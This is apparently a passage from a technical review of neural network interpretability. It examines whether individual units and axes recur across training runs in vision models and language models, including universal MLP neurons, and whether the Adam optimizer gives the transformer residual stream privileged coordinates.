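Low m can't fully explain poor matches in wide networks, because under exact weak alignment every used axis has a partner, however wide the layer is. If a large share of units have no counterpart, either those units are unused or redundant, or the layers aren't close enough to being affinely related. Wang and colleagues found very small maximum matches in most convolutional layers, which suggests imperfect alignment.

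A linear map can also fit well when the networks are unrelated. With 2,048 units and only 1,000 test images, it can usually reproduce any responses to those images exactly. The theorem assumes that the affine relation holds over a continuous region of activity, so the map should be checked on images that weren't used to fit it.

Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Networks from different seeds developed more similar dynamics on harder tasks, while their weights became less similar. This supports the general idea of contravariance, but networks can have similar dynamics without matching units.

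In transformers, the argument covers MLP neurons and, in a modified form, attention heads. The residual stream can become weakly aligned across networks, but it has no coordinate-wise nonlinearity to fix its axes. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who tested coordinates of the residual stream, did not find privileged axes in vision transformers. If native axes do recur in the residual stream, there must be another explanation.

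### Training networks towards or away from given axes

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether recurring axes help a network perform its task. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle-CNNs to classify CIFAR-10 images, adding a loss term that either rewarded or penalized similarity to one layer of a reference network, as measured by soft matching. Judging by these totals, they trained ten networks with the reward and ten with the penalty for each of five AlexNet layers and four Myrtle-CNN layers.

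After 20 epochs, the networks trained towards the reference axes were more accurate than those trained away from them. The difference was statistically significant for every layer (p < 0.0001) and grew with depth. The researchers attribute it to nonlinear activation functions making some axes more useful than others. This explanation fits Brown and colleagues' finding that rotating a layer before its ReLU did more damage in later layers.

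The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the axes, because soft matching also depends on the information in the population as a whole. Training a network towards a competent reference guides it to the distinctions between images that matter, while training it away from the reference forces it to avoid useful responses. These effects could produce a difference in accuracy even if every choice of axes were equally good. Training towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference would help separate these explanations.

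The comparison between the two groups also doesn't show whether alignment improved accuracy or misalignment reduced it. Telling these apart would require networks trained without the extra term. The networks were trained for only 20 epochs, so alignment could have made learning faster without raising the accuracy they would eventually have reached.

### Activation functions and training methods

George Bird's experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* isolate the activation function more cleanly. They use autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained on MNIST and CIFAR. Bird applied the nonlinearity along a chosen set of directions, mostly different from the unit axes. To avoid favoring any direction by other means, he started from random weights with no preferred direction, trained with momentum gradient descent, and used no normalization or regularization.

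The method sweeps a narrow cone through the plane containing two of the chosen directions and measures the share of activation patterns inside it. In one MNIST network with 24 units and 48 chosen directions, the cone extended about 26 degrees from its center. In 24 dimensions, such a cone covers less than a billionth of all directions, so evenly scattered patterns would almost never fall inside it, and few patterns did before training. After training, the share rose and fell as the cone passed the chosen directions, by around 90% of the data in some planes and hardly at all in many others.

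Bird repeated the sweep in a smaller network along random directions and along the ordinary unit axes, and neither gave a comparable signal. The compressed layer had no activation function immediately before it, so the nonlinearity couldn't have positioned the patterns directly, and the network must have learned weights that did.

The experiment doesn't test recurrence across seeds. Two networks with the same activation function have the same favored directions, but they could still use those directions for different features, because the tuning along each one also depends on the task and the course of training.

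Vision transformers can be used to test whether specialized units need a nonlinearity, because the outputs of their layers have no activation function of their own. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, studied these outputs alongside several convolutional networks. They used each network to predict one person's fMRI responses to natural images. They ranked the units by the size of their weights in a first regression, then ran a second using only the highest-ranked units. If a small fraction of the units predicts the responses nearly as well as all of them, the relevant information is concentrated in specialized units.

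Robinson and Bonner compared the native axes with random rotations and with principal components, the axes that capture the most variance. In some transformers, a small set of native units predicted the responses as well as an equally small set of principal components, and better than randomly rotated axes. Specialized units can therefore appear in layer outputs to which no activation function is applied. These layers have nonlinearities inside their branches, but none after the branches are summed.

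Specialization depended on training as well as architecture. With the same vision transformer design, self-supervised training and training on image-text pairs produced more specialization than supervised ImageNet classification. The image-text networks also learned from different data, so the training objective may not fully explain their greater specialization.

Units can score well on this measure simply because their responses are large. The regression penalizes large weights, which favors high-variance units, and principal components concentrate variance by design. A few native units with very large activations could therefore score as well as the first principal components without having distinctive tuning. The results also come from one person's brain and don't test whether the same units appear in a retrained network.

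These findings suggest that something other than an activation function can single out a layer's axes. Robinson and Bonner point to optimizers such as Adam as a likely cause. De Varda and colleagues found that the largest increase in basis privilege in Pythia came after roughly 30,000 of 143,000 training steps, which also suggests that language models acquire it through learning.

### The cost of mixing two factors in one neuron

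Energy use may explain why a network prefers some axes over others that would carry the same information. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) assume that neurons can't have negative firing rates and that activity uses energy. They prove that a linear code for independent factors then uses the least energy when each neuron responds to only one factor.

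Suppose two independent factors, e1 and e2, such as an object's size and its brightness, each vary evenly from −1 to 1. If a separate neuron represents each factor, each neuron needs a baseline of 1 to keep its response from falling below zero, so the responses are e1 + 1 and e2 + 1. If energy is the average squared response, each neuron uses its variance plus its squared baseline, 1/3 + 1, and the pair uses 8/3.

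If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons represent (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e2 − e1)/√2. Their variances stay the same, but each neuron's lowest value is now −√2, so each needs a baseline of √2. Each neuron's mean squared activity is then 1/3 + 2, for a total of 14/3. This is 1.75 times the total for the unrotated code, which carries the same information.

The general proof follows the same steps. A neuron with weights w1 and w2 on the two factors needs a baseline of |w1| + |w2|, whose square is w1² + w2² + 2|w1||w2|. Fixing the total variance also fixes the sum of the squared weights across neurons, so only the last term depends on how the factors are mixed. That term is zero exactly when each neuron responds to a single factor.

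Whittington and colleagues tested the constraints in small linear networks that received mixtures of six independent factors. With non-negative activity and penalties on activity and weights, the networks developed a separate group of neurons for each factor. Removing any one of these constraints made neurons mix factors. In deep ReLU networks trained on nonlinear data, units mixed factors in early layers and separated them in later ones. But Li and colleagues found AlexNet's best-matched units in the first layer, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain the recurring edge detectors there.

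If two networks each separate the same factors, their units will match, although one may use more copies of a unit than the other. But the theorem covers only responses that are linear in the factors. After publication, Whittington and colleagues corrected their second theorem, which had omitted this condition, and gave a counterexample. In it, four neurons with ReLU responses represent the positive and negative parts of the two rotated axes, so none needs a baseline. The activity penalty for this mixed code is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with readout weights of the same total size.

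Four ReLU neurons can also represent the positive and negative parts of e1 and e2 separately, with the same energy penalty of 2/3. When neurons can split factors this way, the penalty in this example is the same for both sets of axes. The networks in which Whittington and colleagues saw separation after nonlinear processing therefore provide experimental support beyond the theorem. Ordinary image classifiers often have ReLUs and a penalty on weights, but they are rarely trained with an explicit penalty on activity.

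The linear result also doesn't require the factors to be statistically independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show that it depends on which combinations of values occur. A mixed neuron needs a high baseline when both factors can reach their extremes together. If those combinations never occur, mixing can be more efficient. Suppose the possible values fill a diamond with corners at −1 and 1 on each axis, so that |e1| + |e2| never exceeds 1. Separate neurons still need baselines of 1, but the rotated ones need only 0.71, so the rotated code is more efficient even if e1 and e2 are uncorrelated.

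Two networks that receive inputs with the same range of combinations would then favor the same axes, whether or not those axes match the factors a person would name. Whittington and Dorrell apply this reasoning mainly to the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. They consider vision harder because researchers often don't know which task or algorithm the visual system implements, and so can't predict which factors its neurons should separate.

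## MLP neurons that reappear in retrained language models

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem covers a transformer's MLP neurons but not its residual stream, so these neurons are the natural place to look for recurring axes in a language model. A feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), takes the normalized residual-stream vector x and computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

Each row of W_in, with its bias, determines one neuron's pre-activation. σ acts on each pre-activation separately, and W_out maps the results to an update to the residual stream. In GPT-2, σ is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

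As with ReLU, the next weight matrix can undo a reordering of the neurons but generally not a rotation of their pre-activations. The neuron axes therefore matter within one model, but separately trained models could still have differently tuned neurons.

### Matching neurons across five training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether individual neurons reappear across seeds. They used five training runs each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, with some further experiments on Pythia-160M. The runs of each model had the same architecture and training data. The researchers chose these favorable conditions to get a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect between models that differ in more than their seed.

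GPT2-medium has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, or 98,304 in total. Gurnee and colleagues correlated each neuron in one reference run with every neuron in the other four runs, about 39 billion pairs. The tuning curves covered 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. With so many tokens, chance correlations are tiny, so the test didn't need held-out data. The researchers left out line breaks, padding and the token that marks the start of a text.

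For the rotated baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in a layer of the other model with random mixtures of them, using weights drawn from a normal distribution. This is close to a rotation. With 4,096 neurons, it typically changes the distances between activation patterns by only about 1%. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is then

e(i) = average over the other models of [best match among neurons − best match among mixtures].

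This excess measures the basis privilege of a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess was above 0.5, but noted that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

| Model | MLP neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.2% |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.3% |

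Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share of universal neurons may shrink in larger models, but size can't explain why Pythia-160M has less than a third of GPT2-small's share, since the two have the same number of layers and neurons. They differ in training text, position encoding, and use of dropout, which randomly disables part of a network during training. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights. If several neurons in the reference model have nearly the same tuning curve, each can count as universal, so there are fewer distinct recurring axes than universal neurons.

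The matches did not depend much on which run the researchers compared. For universal neurons, the best correlation in the most similar run was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar run. Li and colleagues' percentages for AlexNet, by contrast, came from a single pair of networks.

### What the recurring neurons do

Universal neurons differed from other neurons in ways that could be measured within a single model. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that detects something rare. The pre-activations of other neurons were usually close to a normal distribution, as they would be if each neuron added up many unrelated influences. Universal neurons also tended to have large weights, even though training penalized large weights.

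To find out what the universal neurons detect, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of a neuron's variance the label explains. Suppose a neuron averages 10 on the 5% of tokens that follow a comma and 0 elsewhere, with a variance of 1 within each group. Its total variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75, and the label explains 4.75 of that, or 83%.

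The most common family was *unigram neurons*, which respond to one token (a word or part of a word). They were mostly in the first two layers, often with several near-duplicates. Some were *alphabet neurons*, which respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters had at least one universal alphabet neuron. Other neurons in the earliest layers tracked a token's position in the text. *Previous-token neurons*, such as one that is active after a comma, were most common in layers 4 to 6.

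*Syntax neurons* for negation, plurals and verb forms occurred throughout the network. *Semantic neurons* responded to a subject or type of text, such as medical writing or places in Canada. There are probably more semantic neurons than the tests could detect, because topics are harder to label automatically than letters or commas.

Token identities are the same in every run, which may help explain why neurons near the input, such as those that detect one word, recur. The syntax and semantic neurons are stronger evidence that separately trained models learn the same distinctions, because no single input token defines what they detect.

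Gurnee and colleagues also studied how universal neurons affect the model's predictions. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces next-token scores shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. In later layers, almost all universal neurons affected a coherent group of tokens. One lowered the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Such *suppression neurons* were active far more often when the next token did belong to the group they suppressed. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain and keep the model from being overconfident. Other neurons raised the scores of the same tokens, so the prediction may combine several imperfect estimates.

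*Entropy neurons* affect a model's confidence without favoring any group of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT2-medium that had very large output weights but almost no direct effect on the token scores. Before computing the scores, the model divides its final vector by the vector's standard deviation. The neuron's large output increases that standard deviation, which shrinks all the scores. If this halves three scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probability of the top token falls from 87% to 67% and the ranking stays the same. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, also found that entropy neurons work by scaling down the scores. Gurnee and colleagues identified these neurons by their weights and found another in GPT2-small. That is evidence that the mechanism recurs, but they did not establish that the neurons' tuning curves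 match.

### Moving the threshold

An excess of 0.5 is a stricter requirement than a correlation of 0.5. A neuron that correlates at 0.2 with the best random mixture needs a partner that correlates with it at 0.7 to pass, and one that correlates at 0.5 or more with a mixture cannot pass. Neurons that carry a strong shared component could therefore fail even with near-perfect partners.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five GPT2-small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens and three thresholds. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold.

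| Training steps | Excess above 0.6 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the number of universal neurons from about 890 to about 4,180. These thresholds show no natural break between universal neurons and the rest, so "1–5% of neurons" describes the upper end of a continuous range. The other 95% don't necessarily have arbitrary tuning, since a neuron with an excess of 0.2 still matches its partner better than any random mixture. The average excess over all neurons would better measure whether the native axes recur, because it needs no threshold.

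Nandan and colleagues' 5.71% is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for the same architecture, partly because the two studies counted differently. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess over four models before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of models. A neuron with an excess of 0.6 in two models and 0.3 in the other two averages 0.45, so it misses Gurnee and colleagues' threshold but counts in half of Nandan and colleagues' comparisons. Nandan and colleagues also used fewer tokens and stopped three quarters of the way through training.

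Most of the recurrence appeared early. A quarter of the way through training, the share of neurons above 0.5 had reached 83% of its later value. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% did in the last two layers.

Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to non-universal neurons changed them very little. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned. If they removed all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, the small effect would be surprising, because it would imply that the model makes nearly the same predictions without most of its MLP neurons. But they call the non-universal neurons a control group, which might mean they removed only a sample of them. Even then, universal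 neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing them would probably do more damage whether or not they recurred. A fairer control would match the groups for layer and weight size.

### Larger models and different model families

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* counts mutual best matches in language models with up to about 30 billion parameters. The researchers compared the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, which differ in design and training data as well as in seed. Because the families split text into tokens differently, they averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models.

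The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. This supports Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the share shrinks with size, but their counts don't follow the same rule. A power of 0.6 would predict an increase from about 1,530 universal neurons in GPT2-small to about 2,800 in GPT2-medium, where they found 1,253. The two studies used different criteria for a match, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

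The researchers explain the shrinking share of matching neurons by assuming that features compete for neurons. The feature ranked r in importance has a value proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. A network has a limited total amount of isolation to divide among features, proportional to its number of neurons N, and isolating a feature brings diminishing returns. The best allocation then gives clean neurons only to the most important features, down to a rank that grows as N^(1/β). A power of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. The less important features share neurons in ways that differ between networks. This would explain why matches grow more slowly than neurons, but the researchers assume from the start that separately trained networks rank the features alike.

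Matched neurons can be very specific. The researchers used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that responded to JavaScript scored only 0.09. This compares one chosen neuron with another, but matched neurons were also more selective on average in larger models.

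The study lacks a rotated baseline. Its main control uses untrained networks, and another shuffles the inputs to one trained model. Shuffling destroys both the geometry the models share and any match between individual neurons, whereas rotating one model's activations would destroy only the match. Random mixtures of neurons might therefore also produce more mutual best matches than the shuffled data, and the study doesn't establish how many.

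Varying size and seed separately would require many runs of the same architecture, which *PolyPythias* (2025) provides, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. No published study seems to have compared MLP neurons across these runs yet. De Varda and colleagues included a Pythia-160M trained from a second seed but compared hidden-state coordinates, not MLP neurons. Repeating the excess-correlation test at all five sizes would show whether the share of recurring neurons falls with model size when the architecture and training data stay the same.

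### Small circuits in a single model

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most of what a network does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the usefulness of neurons differently, by measuring how many a model needs for a particular behavior. It studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is".

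They looked for a *circuit*, a small set of units that produces the behavior by itself. To test one, they held every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also held the circuit's own units at their averages to check that the preference disappeared. For each of four sentence types, they selected the units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

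About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly. This made neurons about as efficient as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to find more interpretable units. Earlier comparisons had favored those features partly because they used the MLP's *output*, after W_out has mixed the neurons. With the same selection method, circuits of output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on the neurons but not on the output coordinates. However, W_out also compresses the neurons into fewer dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation.

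In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

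These experiments show that neurons can be effective units for explaining one model, but they are not evidence that the same neurons recur in a model trained from another seed. Two models can both have sparse circuits with differently tuned neurons. Suppose one model has a neuron that is active for all singular subjects, while another has one neuron for singular people and one for singular objects. Both models need very few neurons to choose the verb. If half of all subjects are singular and half of the singular subjects are people, the first model's neuron has a correlation of only 0.58 with each of the second model's two neurons. The first model's neuron would fail the test for universal neurons if its rotated baseline were above 0.08.

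The neuron groups for Dallas resemble those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model using learned features. But a shared sequence of steps, from city to state to capital, is much weaker evidence of shared tuning than matching tuning curves would be, especially since the researchers grouped the neurons by hand.

### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that some transcoder features resemble individual MLP neurons, although researchers had been looking to transcoders for an alternative to neurons. A *transcoder* is a substitute for an MLP layer, usually with more units (called features), that learns to reproduce the layer's output while keeping only a few features active at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output weights both had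 a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same MLP neuron.

Researchers examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of features but accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activations. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar input and output weights. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

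| Features in transcoder | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features were therefore far more stable than other features. But both transcoders in each pair were trained to imitate the same fixed language model, so a feature that copies one of the model's neurons can recur because both transcoders had that neuron as a target. Two linear networks with the same word embeddings have matching axes for a similar reason. The result doesn't show that the neuron would reappear if someone retrained Gemma.

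The way the researchers trained the transcoders may also help explain why other features rarely recurred. Many of these features stayed close to their random starting weights, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so different seeds would leave them with different weights. Transcoders trained with another method had a substantial number of recurring features that did not correspond to single neurons.

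Neurons also miss some things that transcoders capture. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but less interpretable over their full range. Gurnee and colleagues computed correlations over all tokens, which include that full range, so two neurons in separately trained models could respond most strongly to the same thing and still fall short of the correlation threshold because their weaker responses differ.

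## How an optimizer gives the residual stream preferred coordinates

A nonlinearity fixes the axes of a transformer's MLP neurons, but no such operation acts on the residual stream. Attention heads and MLPs read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so its coordinates are arbitrary in principle, because they can be rotated and the matrices adjusted without changing the model's output. In trained models, however, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. The optimizer is the most likely cause, though some details of the architecture also matter.

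### Rotating the stream without changing the output

Let x be the stream vector for one token and Q a rotation matrix. To turn x into Qx throughout the model, a researcher multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the right. Since QᵀQ = I, a reading matrix W gives the same result as before:

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx.

An attention head reads the stream through three matrices, which produce the same queries, keys and values as before. The head compares queries with keys to compute each earlier token's weight, so the weights don't change, and neither does the weighted sum of values, v. The head's output matrix W_o has become QW_o, so the head adds QW_o v to the stream, which is its old update rotated by Q. In an MLP, the nonlinearity receives the same pre-activations as before, and QW_out again writes a rotated update. If u is the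 old update, the new sum is Qx + Qu = Q(x + u). The stream therefore remains a rotated copy of the original until the last matrix, which undoes the rotation and produces the token scores.

Normalization needs more care. Many models apply RMSNorm before each block:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x).

RMS(x) is the root-mean-square size of the coordinates, and ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain in g. A rotation preserves the length of x, so it leaves RMS(x) unchanged, but other linear transformations generally change it. The gains depend on the axes because they stretch some coordinates more than others, but the next matrix can absorb them. If the gains for two coordinates are 2 and 1, and a row of the next matrix is (3, 5), changing the row to (6, 5) and setting both gains to 1 gives the same result.

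LayerNorm, the normalization used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, converts LayerNorm networks to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. The converted model computes the same function, and its residual stream can then be rotated freely.

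If GPT2-small's 768 residual stream coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each would have an average correlation of about 0.12 with its best match in a copy of the model whose residual stream has been randomly rotated. Yet the two models would make identical predictions, and all their MLP neurons would match perfectly. A low match between stream coordinates is therefore no evidence that two models compute different things.

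This symmetry is useful in *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Suppose a layer has 1,024 activations, where one is 100 and the rest are typically about 1 in size. With 15 evenly spaced levels from −100 to 100, neighbouring levels are about 14 apart, so nearly all the ordinary values round to zero. A rotation can spread the large value over all the coordinates, so that it adds only about 3 to each. The largest activation is then around 6, so 15 levels covering the new range are about 0.9 apart, and most of the information survives.

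*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used such rotations to run the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 4-bit weights, activations and cached keys and values. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 0.47 on a standard text collection. Rotating the stream adds no computation when the model runs, because the rotation is built into the weights, although the method needs some extra rotations inside the blocks. According to *DFRot* (2024), later methods such as SpinQuant learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

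If the stream's native axes were already at a random angle to its features, another random rotation would not make the activations easier to round. The success of these methods therefore suggests that the native axes are unusual.

### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. Elhage and colleagues investigated the cause of these large values in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

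In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates, a typical layer had outlier activations in 20 to 60 coordinates over about 131,000 tokens. An activation counted as an outlier if its absolute value was above 6.

To avoid depending on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues also measured *kurtosis*, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For one token's stream vector, it is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 1,279 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution and one outlier of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in their model, but almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating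 the same activations.

High kurtosis shows that the native axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they are arbitrary, because features aligned with the axes would also give that value if their activations were normally distributed.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, since it is the only operation in the forward pass that depends on the stream's axes. The researchers trained a model without the mean subtraction and with a single gain for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

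Another possible cause was rounding in floating-point arithmetic. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so training might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the stream of a trained model by the method above. The loss hardly changed, varying much less than it does between training seeds.

Rounding could still have influenced training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. The first applied the same rotation, or its inverse, wherever a block read from or wrote to the stream. All its blocks therefore worked in one set of coordinates, while the stream between them used another. The second used a different rotation at each of these points, so no two blocks worked in the same coordinates.

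Both models trained as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the blocks' coordinates, heavy tails reappeared in the model with one shared rotation but were very small in the model with independent rotations. The outliers therefore depended on the coordinates of the weights rather than those of the stream, and grew large only when many layers used the same coordinates. This is strong evidence that rounding in the stream is not the cause.

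Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimizer used to train all these models, after ruling out other explanations. They did not claim to have proved this, because another mechanism could also act on the coordinates in which a model stores its weights.

### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the parameters θ by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

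m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so every parameter moves by about η regardless of the size of its gradient.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a gradient of (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent takes the step −(0.3, 0.1), while Adam takes the step −(0.1, 0.1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41). The table gives the step each method computes from this rotated gradient, in both the rotated and the original coordinates.

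| Method | Step without rotation | Step in rotated coordinates | Rotated step in original coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −(0.3, 0.1) | −(0.283, −0.141) | −(0.3, 0.1) |
| Adam | −(0.1, 0.1) | −(0.1, −0.1) | −(0.141, 0) |

Gradient descent makes the same update in either set of coordinates, but Adam changes both parameters in one set and only the first parameter in the other.

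*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes the difference to Adam's squaring of individual gradients, because squaring and then rotating does not give the same result as rotating and then squaring. Adam does treat coordinates the same way when they are reordered or their signs are flipped. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, passes Singh's test for rotations, as do Muon and Shampoo, optimizers that process the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. A version of Adam with one v̂ for all parameters also passes, so the difference comes from scaling each parameter separately, not from adaptive scaling in general.

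Singh tested this with pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function. The models in each pair differed only by a rotation of the query and key coordinates inside each attention head, which cancels out when the head compares queries with keys. Both then trained on the same data in the same order. Under Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as those of models that differed only by tiny random changes to the weights. By the end of training, the matrices that determine how heads compare tokens differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the rotation had no more effect than the tiny changes did. The experiment rotated coordinates inside attention heads, but the same algebra applies to the residual stream.

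The choice of axes can also affect what a network learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, used Adam to train small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. The networks learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one, but they learned a straight boundary when the data was rotated by less than 6 degrees.

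Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. This is consistent with the good performance of Elhage and colleagues' rotated models, because the GPT-2 experiment mixed parameters from across the network, while Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream. Adam seems to benefit from some features of the usual coordinates, but not from the stream's particular axes.

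None of this explains why Adam would produce outliers. In the two-parameter example, Adam's first step is more even across the coordinates than the gradient is. Nobody has fully explained how repeating such steps many times produces a few very large coordinates.

### Changing the optimizer

A direct test is to train the same model with different optimizers. One experiment did this with a 12-million-parameter language model that learned to write simple children's stories. Its *excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with gradient descent plus momentum. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but it did reach it, so a worse model can't explain the missing outliers.

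Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-2 models of about 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still scales each coordinate separately, as Adam does, but along the rotated axes. All the models below used a single gain for all coordinates and a modified attention function. The two models that used gradient descent were trained for eight times as long as the others.

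| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales each parameter separately, without averaging the gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam provides the best evidence that the axes matter, because it performed about as well as Adam in the same number of steps and differed only in the axes along which it applied the scaling.

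However, OrthoAdam did not prevent outliers when Kaul and colleagues restored a separate gain for each coordinate, and kurtosis rose from 3 to 381. Elhage and colleagues had found outliers in models trained with Adam without separate gains, so the gains are not necessary for outliers, but they may be another source. Folding the gains into the next matrix doesn't change a finished model's output, but during training each gain is a parameter attached to a particular axis.

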